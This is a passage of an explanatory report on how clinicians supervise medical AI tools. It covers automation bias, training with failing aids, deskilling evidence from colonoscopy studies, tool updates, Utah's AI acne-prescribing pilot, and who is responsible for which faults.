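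Asking physicians to think about their trust in AI may not be enough either. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a quasi-experiment, a comparison without full random assignment, in which physicians read patients' histories and AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses. One group also had to estimate how accurate the AI was. This group diagnosed no more accurately than the other and overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The physicians got no feedback on when they were trusting the AI too much, and people can hardly correct their trust in a tool without finding out how often it is wrong.

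"Training" can also mean medical training rather than training in AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 21 clinicians assess children's records for autism, with and without an AI tool. None had any formal education in AI. When the tool was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training were right in 67% of decisions, while those still in training were never right, though the result for those in training seems to rest on only four decisions. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI literacy training to reduce automation bias, but their results are more in line with the wound care experiments, in which knowing the clinical subject protected people from wrong advice.

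### Practising with a tool that fails

Better evidence on training comes from engineering. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students had first learned to find faults by hand, and they could open the system's readings at any time to check the aid.

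The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, half of them also saw it fail to raise an alarm for two of ten faults. The other half practised with an aid that worked perfectly. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault until the system reached a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had practised with failures. The students who had practised also checked the readings more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute versus 14. The analysis included only 23 students, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

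The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. When the aid later named the wrong fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and practice with missed alarms made no difference. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had seen wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

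The students who had only heard the warning learned from the aid's first real failure. When it missed another fault, only 22% of them overlooked it, about the same as in the group given practice. But a clinician who learns this way could miss a cancer the first time the aid fails.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested the same idea on 88 engineering students, using an aid that gave wrong diagnoses. All the students had passed a test of finding faults by hand, and the researchers had told them always to check the aid. At the end of the session, the aid named the wrong fault. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen an earlier wrong diagnosis.

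Five of those 11 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but four of the five seem not to have taken in what they saw. An audit that counts clicks would have recorded all five as careful. Practice can get people to look at the readings, but it cannot guarantee that they will notice the problem.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In these experiments, instructions did not prevent it, since most of the students who had only heard a warning still missed the first failure. Training did not fully prevent it either, since some students made the error even after practising with failures. But errors fell from nine to two with that practice, and such a reduction would be well worth having in a hospital.

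These findings may not transfer fully to medicine. The students were tested within hours, and anyone who interpreted the readings correctly could always find the right answer. In contrast, a faint shadow on a mammogram can remain ambiguous however long a radiologist looks. Practice with failures might therefore help most with tools like ambient scribes, because the doctor was in the room and usually knows what the patient said. It may help less when the evidence is hard to interpret.

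If the effect of training is as specific in medicine, clinicians need to practise with each kind of failure for each tool. Radiologists who practise only with false marks from a lung nodule program may not get better at noticing the nodules it misses. A course on AI scribes would need examples of omissions and misattributions as well as invented statements, which are the easiest of the three to write.

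Such an exercise should also include plenty of correct advice. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust dropped sharply after a single failure and recovered slowly, even though the aid was working again. The two engineering experiments focused on over-reliance, so they provide little evidence of how much good advice people reject after such practice. *Do as AI say* proposes that physicians first work through a library of selected cases that show a tool's strengths and weaknesses, but does not specify what this would look like in practice.

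### Changing the tool instead

A hospital can also change what clinicians see on the screen. Qazi, Ali and colleagues in Lahore tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians could again choose whether to consult the recommendations.

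One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw what the researchers call a nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. It combined ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set expectations, with an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated each case's rating by averaging the ratings of three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

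This is encouraging because the additions helped physicians who had already had AI training. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two additions. The traffic light is also more than a nudge, because it shows the physician how three other models rated the answer. A physician could score higher by following the light, and so relying on four models instead of one, without examining the case any more carefully.

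The light would probably also be less useful with a tool that is usually right. Suppose it turns red for 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

| | Half of answers wrong, as in the trial | One in 20 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 cases | 500 | 50 |
| Red lights on wrong answers | 350 | 35 |
| Red lights on right answers | 50 | 95 |
| Share of red lights that are justified | 88% | 27% |
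| Wrong answers without a red light | 150 | 15 |

In the trial, physicians would have learned that a red light usually meant an error. At the lower error rate, almost three in four red lights would be false alarms, and physicians might start to ignore them. The remaining 15 errors could also be the hardest to catch, because physicians would be reassured by both the light and ChatGPT.

Everett and colleagues also changed the tool, customising GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate on diagnosis. They did this because, as *From Tool to Teammate* explains, physicians' lack of skill in writing prompts had been suggested as one reason for the poor results in the trial by Goh and colleagues. Nobody in Everett and colleagues' trial used ordinary GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of the physicians' improvement came from the redesign.

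Clinicians may also get some training from using the tool itself. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a study of AI Consult, which reviews a clinician's work during real patient visits and gives a red, yellow or green response. Over time, clinicians who had the tool had fewer visits in which their first entry got a red response. They seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out.

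This is behaviour at work, which ranks higher on the scale than any simulated case. At follow-up, patient-reported outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups with and without the tool, so it is not clear that patients were better off. Some clinicians may have learned to write whatever satisfied the software, but doctors' own grading of the visits matched the severity shown by the tool's colours. The clinicians who most often ignored red responses slipped back towards the end of the period. The study suggests that they may have been generally disengaged, so even a tool that teaches will not reach everybody.

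All of this evidence concerns clinicians who learned from a tool that was mostly right. It does not show that they got better at noticing when the tool was wrong, and they may have got worse at this if they came to treat its responses as the standard of good care.

Unlike courses, interface changes reach agency doctors who missed the training day, and staff don't have to remember them on a night shift. But they can also fail, as explanations often did when the AI's advice was wrong. A hospital can change only the tools it controls. A doctor who asks a chatbot a question on a personal phone gets none of the hospital's safeguards and has only their own training and habits as protection.

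### A trial that would settle the question

The studies fall short of the question in different ways.

| Study | Highest outcome it measured | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Satisfaction and confidence | Nothing |
| Xin and colleagues | Self-rated literacy and critical thinking | Students with more and less AI use |
| Teng and colleagues | Performance on examination questions | No, correct or misleading explanations |
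| Hayden and colleagues | Performance on one case | Before and after using a chatbot |
| Lahore GPT-4o trial | Performance on written cases | With and without GPT-4o |
| Lahore trial with planted errors | Performance on written cases | Advice with and without errors |
| Qazi and colleagues | Performance on written cases | With and without a nudge |
| *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* | Patient-reported outcomes (no significant difference) | With and without AI Consult |
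| Bahner and colleagues | Errors in an engineering simulation | Practice with and without failures |

Of these, only the engineering experiment varied the training and then counted the errors that people missed. A medical version could randomise clinics using the same tool to four groups: practice with the tool's failures, a change to the interface, both, or neither. Randomising clinics instead of individual doctors would stop trained doctors from passing on what they learned to colleagues in the comparison group. Clinics without the practice sessions would get an equally long course on another subject, so that extra attention alone could not explain a difference.

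Clinicians would work through cases before and after the training, both unaided and with the tool, which would give right advice on some cases and wrong advice on others. The main results would be how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Some of the tool's failures should be of a kind the clinicians did not practise in training, to test whether the effect is as narrow in medicine as it was in the spacecraft simulation.

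Clinicians should then be tested during ordinary work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice, and uses health care as its example. A hospital could add an invented patient's scan, with a wrong AI reading, to a radiologist's list, so that no real patient would depend on the answer. Planting an error in a real patient's notes would be much riskier, because somebody would have to remove it every time the clinician missed it.

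Measurements of a course's effect would have to continue for months, because a large benefit in the first week could disappear by the time the tool makes its next serious mistake. Each correct answer from the tool may encourage a clinician to check a little less. Reichenbach and colleagues describe such a loop, in which people put in less effort, nothing bad happens, and so they put in even less. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) addresses how to define and measure effects when people use an algorithm repeatedly.

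A trial of this kind would need about 140 clinicians, 70 with the training and 70 without. This assumes that untrained clinicians accept 40% of wrong advice, that the researchers want to detect a fall to 30%, that each clinician sees ten wrong answers, and that some clinicians are consistently a little more careful than others. The same 140 could also test the interface change, provided that the training and the interface change do not alter each other's effects much. Randomising whole clinics would require more clinicians, but a large hospital group could manage it.

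Measuring harm to patients is far harder. Suppose the tool is wrong in 1% of cases and one in 20 accepted errors injures somebody. If training cut the share of errors that clinicians accept from 40% to 30%, injuries would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 10,000 cases. Detecting that difference would take more than a million cases in each group, roughly 20 times the size of each group in the Swedish mammography trial. For most tools, researchers will have to measure an earlier outcome instead, such as how many wrong recommendations end up in a prescription, a referral or a signed note.

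Health systems that plan to train all their staff could partly test, at little cost, whether training makes AI use safer by choosing at random which hospitals go first. Staff at every hospital would do the same drills, and the hospitals still waiting for training would serve as the comparison. If trained staff caught no more planted errors than untrained staff, the health system could change the course before paying to train the rest.

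## What happens when skills fade, tools change or the AI is better than its supervisor?

Passing a test of AI oversight shows what a clinician can do on one day with one version of a tool. After that, the clinician's skills may fade, the supplier may change the tool, or the tool may become so accurate that the clinician can no longer judge its answers.

### Does working with AI erode unaided skill?

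Deskilling is the loss of a skill through relying on a tool to do the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates tend to have fewer cancers later.

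Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program that marks suspected growths on the screen. The program ran only on some days, so doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before its introduction, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

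This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine patients on their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

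Results with the program switched on also raise doubts about the deskilling explanation. Endoscopists using the program found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than the 28.4% before they had it. In an earlier trial, it had raised detection by about a fifth. Deskilling may have cancelled the whole benefit, but it seems at least as likely that the patients or the pace of work had changed.

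The fall was also uneven. The centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%) dropped by 12 percentage points, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation for the fall at all four centres. Detection of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change.

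Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its rooms.

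| Study | Endoscopists | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On some days, while using AI on others | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the AI was removed | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | After the AI was removed | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
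| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no beginners | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

The Norwegian figures are for polyps of at least 5 mm rather than adenomas, so a decline confined to tiny growths would not show up. A modest loss is also possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists includes a fall of about 5 points. AI had not improved these doctors' results while they were using it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation: deskilling may occur while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, then disappear once the AI is gone.

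The Japanese result is reassuring about the long term, but three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that developers of the AI were on the research team. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although the Polish study included none.

Sánchez seems right to class the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or a weak design that others should test. Patient Safety Learning goes much too far when it writes, in its summary of the UK white paper, that the endoscopists' skill "had not been exercised" and "had atrophied". They did 47% of their later examinations without AI, so they were still exercising it.

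### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning it wrongly

Experienced doctors can lose a skill, and trainees who have always had AI may never acquire it. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9% before they had it. After the AI was removed, they did no better than at the start, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients, so they had learned little from using it. They had all done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so the study does not show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the first day.

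A trainee can also learn the skill wrongly. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists will wait for the AI's marks instead of searching the bowel systematically (letter printed beside one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. The AI cannot mark a growth hidden behind a fold if the camera never shows it, so a trainee who looks mainly for marks may leave parts of the bowel unseen.

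A good detection rate can hide this problem, because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. That is possible, but invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook. The researchers also did not assign patients to rooms at random, so a gap this large may mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI.

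These problems need different tests. A hospital can detect a lost skill by comparing doctors with their own earlier results. Trainees have no earlier results, so they need an unaided test before they start using AI. To tell whether someone has learned to search badly, a supervisor has to watch how they inspect the bowel and check which sizes of growth they find.

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that some loss of skill is acceptable. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and can attend to others, as people do with calculators. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when the AI is absent, faulty or misleading. Oversight depends on many of these abilities. For example, a doctor must be able to find a growth to notice that the program has missed one.

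They recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. But AI-free days may do little unless doctors also find out what they missed. The decline in the Polish study, if it was real, happened to doctors who were working without AI almost half the time.

Switching off a useful tool may also harm patients. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. At those rates, doctors working without AI would find no adenoma in about 14 more patients in every 100. Radiologists can avoid this harm by recording an unaided reading before they turn on the AI's marks. In colonoscopy, a second person could watch the AI's output and speak up before the camera moves on, or the doctor could practise on recorded examinations.

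Audits work better for departments than for individuals. To detect a fall from 28% to 22% reliably in one endoscopist, a hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A department that pools its results can notice a problem within months, but it would be unfair to judge one doctor on so few cases.

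### When the tool changes

Clinicians learn how much to rely on a tool partly from experience with its errors, and an update can make that experience misleading. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, the lung nodule program marked 19 of the 20 nodules but also 185 clear images, so about one mark in eleven was correct.

Suppose an update makes the program mark fewer X-rays. It now marks only 50 clear X-rays, but it catches 15 nodules instead of 19. Almost one mark in four is correct, so a doctor who has got used to dismissing marks quickly will dismiss more real nodules. An X-ray without a mark is also about four times as likely as before to contain a nodule. A doctor who works exactly as before the update therefore trusts marks too little and unmarked X-rays too much.

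Retraining should therefore concentrate on what has changed. The hospital could run 1,000 past X-rays with known diagnoses through both versions. If the outputs differ on 60, doctors can learn most from those. A short session might mix 30 of them, including some that only the new version gets right, with cases where the output stayed the same. In the engineering experiments described earlier, practice with one kind of failure did not protect people from another, so a general reminder to be careful is unlikely to be enough.

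How much reassessment clinicians need should depend on how the tool has changed. A new screen layout may need only a notice and a few minutes of practice. If the tool makes different errors, or makes them more often, clinicians should work through the new cases and then take a test with seeded errors. If the supplier adds a new use, such as reading children's X-rays, the hospital should treat it as a new tool. Supervisors could also review more of the output during the first weeks. No schedule for these steps seems to have been tested, so hospitals would have to compare error rates before and after updates to learn which steps are worthwhile.

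LLMs are harder to manage because a supplier can change a model on its own servers without the hospital noticing. The hospital can use the contract to require the supplier to give notice of changes, and can ask the model the same set of questions every week. If the answers change noticeably, someone should find out why before staff continue to rely on what they learned about the old version.

### Supervising a better diagnostician

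In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

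The comparison was somewhat unfair to doctors. The physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. But the gap is very large, and it should grow as the underlying language models improve, because much of the system's accuracy came from them.

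Given these figures, a generalist who overrules the system on a very hard case merely because they would have given another diagnosis will usually make things worse. If both diagnose 100 such cases and their errors are unrelated, only the system will be right in about 53 and only the generalist in about six. If both tend to get the same cases wrong, the ratio favours the system even more.

A doctor can still check some things when the AI is the better diagnostician. In an invented case, a 52-year-old man is tired, has lost weight and has low blood sodium. An AI system suggests Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little hormone. His GP has never seen a case.

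The GP can first check that the sodium result belongs to this patient and that the system's inputs included his water tablet, which can lower sodium. Real patients forget to mention their medicines, unlike simulated patients, who answer questions accurately and have complete files. The GP can also rephrase the question to check that the answer stays the same, as with any LLM.

The patient's circumstances and wishes also matter. The man lives alone, two hours from a hospital, so sending him home to wait for results would be risky. He may want to know what the tests involve before he agrees to them. An AI system can ask about these things, but somebody has to check that it did and that the plan reflects his answers.

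Finally, the GP can order the hormone test that confirms or rules out Addison's disease. A rare diagnosis can be easy to confirm even though it is hard to think of, which qualifies Sánchez's point that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. A weaker diagnostician can therefore supervise a stronger one quite well if a decisive test exists. Without such a test, as in a choice between two cancer treatments with similar risks, the GP has little basis for approving or rejecting the advice and should bring in a specialist.

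Doctors can also use "context" as an excuse for ignoring good advice. A doctor who wants to overrule a more accurate system should be able to name the fact it lacked, and can then supply that fact and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the doctor has less reason to overrule it, unless the patient does not want the treatment.

### Utah's acne pilot: from every case to a sample

Checking fewer answers may be reasonable if a supervisor adds little by checking each one. Sánchez describes an AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing each result. In a trial with 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

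Utah is testing a gradual reduction in physician review of AI prescriptions. A one-year pilot lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

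Acne cream is a sensible place to start, because most mistakes would be mild and patients can stop using it. But some mistakes would matter more, because doctors avoid certain acne creams in pregnancy. The first 100 patients will reveal only fairly common errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first stage. By the 500th patient, that chance would be below 1%, provided the reviewers recognised the mistake.

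In the last stage, the physician's job changes from protecting each patient to noticing a pattern. If the AI treats 200 patients a week and makes two serious mistakes among them, a physician who checks 20 cases at random each week has a 19% chance of including at least one mistake. Finding the first would take about five weeks on average, and by then the AI would have made about ten serious mistakes. The physician would find problems sooner if the sample deliberately included more patients who could be pregnant or whose photographs are unclear.

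The reviewers also need a rule for when to go back to checking everything. One serious error in a small sample may mean there are many more among the unchecked cases. A major update should probably restart the count, because the checks on the first 500 patients would have tested software that is no longer in use.

The pilot puts responsibility mainly on the company, Nolla Health. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Its terms of use may not disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's output. The company may also give de-identified patient data to outside auditors vetted by the state. This is a clearer division of responsibility than many doctors have when their hospital gives them an AI tool.

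### Whose responsibility?

Critics argue that competency frameworks make individual clinicians accountable for faults that only developers and hospitals can find or fix. The UK white paper gives this argument some support. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, more than 70% of NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services in England, lack documented safety assurance for the AI tools they use. Their clinicians are still fully accountable for decisions they make with those tools.

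Hundreds of US hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. A nurse might have noticed the false alarms, but nothing on the screen showed how many patients the model had missed.

Sánchez also describes an audit of a program that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program overlooked many Black patients. In a simulation, measuring illness directly raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Training ward doctors would not have revealed the problem, because each doctor saw only their own patients and not how the program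 ranked everyone else.

Defenders of individual competence reply that safeguards depend on people who can act on them. A chart showing that a tool's accuracy has dropped helps only if someone understands it and suspends the tool. Hospitals also rely on staff to report changes that can disrupt a tool, such as a new form. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that teams need to recognise when automation is misleading them and act decisively.

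Both sides are right about different faults. It makes sense to assign each fault to whoever can see it and has the power to correct it.

| Fault | Who can best detect it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing facts about one patient | Clinician | Correct them and ask again |
| Poor accuracy in local patients | Hospital | Test the tool before use and monitor it afterwards |
| Training on a misleading measure | Developer or outside auditor | Retrain the model and publish results by patient group |
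| New errors after an update | Supplier and hospital | Compare versions and retrain staff |
| Loss of unaided skill | Department | Audit work done without AI |
| Too little time to check | Employer | Change the schedule or limit the tool |

Under this division, a hospital should not ask clinicians to compensate for a tool it never tested. Local validation, for instance running the tool silently before staff see its output, can keep a bad product out of use. Monitoring then has to include patients the tool did not flag, or the hospital will repeat the mistake made with the sepsis model and count only the cases that triggered alerts.

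A second reader helps when the first reader and the tool may miss the same thing. In the NHS mammography experiment, readers caught 39% of the cancers that the program missed when they used it and 71% when they didn't. If the readers' misses were unrelated, a pair with one reader of each kind would catch about 82% of those cancers. The real figure would be lower, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see, and the extra reader would also raise more false alarms. The second reader has to work without the AI's marks, at least at first, or much of the benefit is lost.

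Second readers cost money, but AI can free some of the staff time they require. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. A screening service could use all of that saving to cut staff, or use part of it to have readers assess a random sample of mammograms without AI. These readings would test the program and help readers maintain their skills.

Ordinary clinics face the same choice. A doctor who takes two minutes to check each of 30 AI-drafted notes before signing needs an hour a day for checking. If the employer fills that hour with more patients, even a well-trained doctor will skim. An employer that cannot spare the hour should use the AI scribe for fewer visits.
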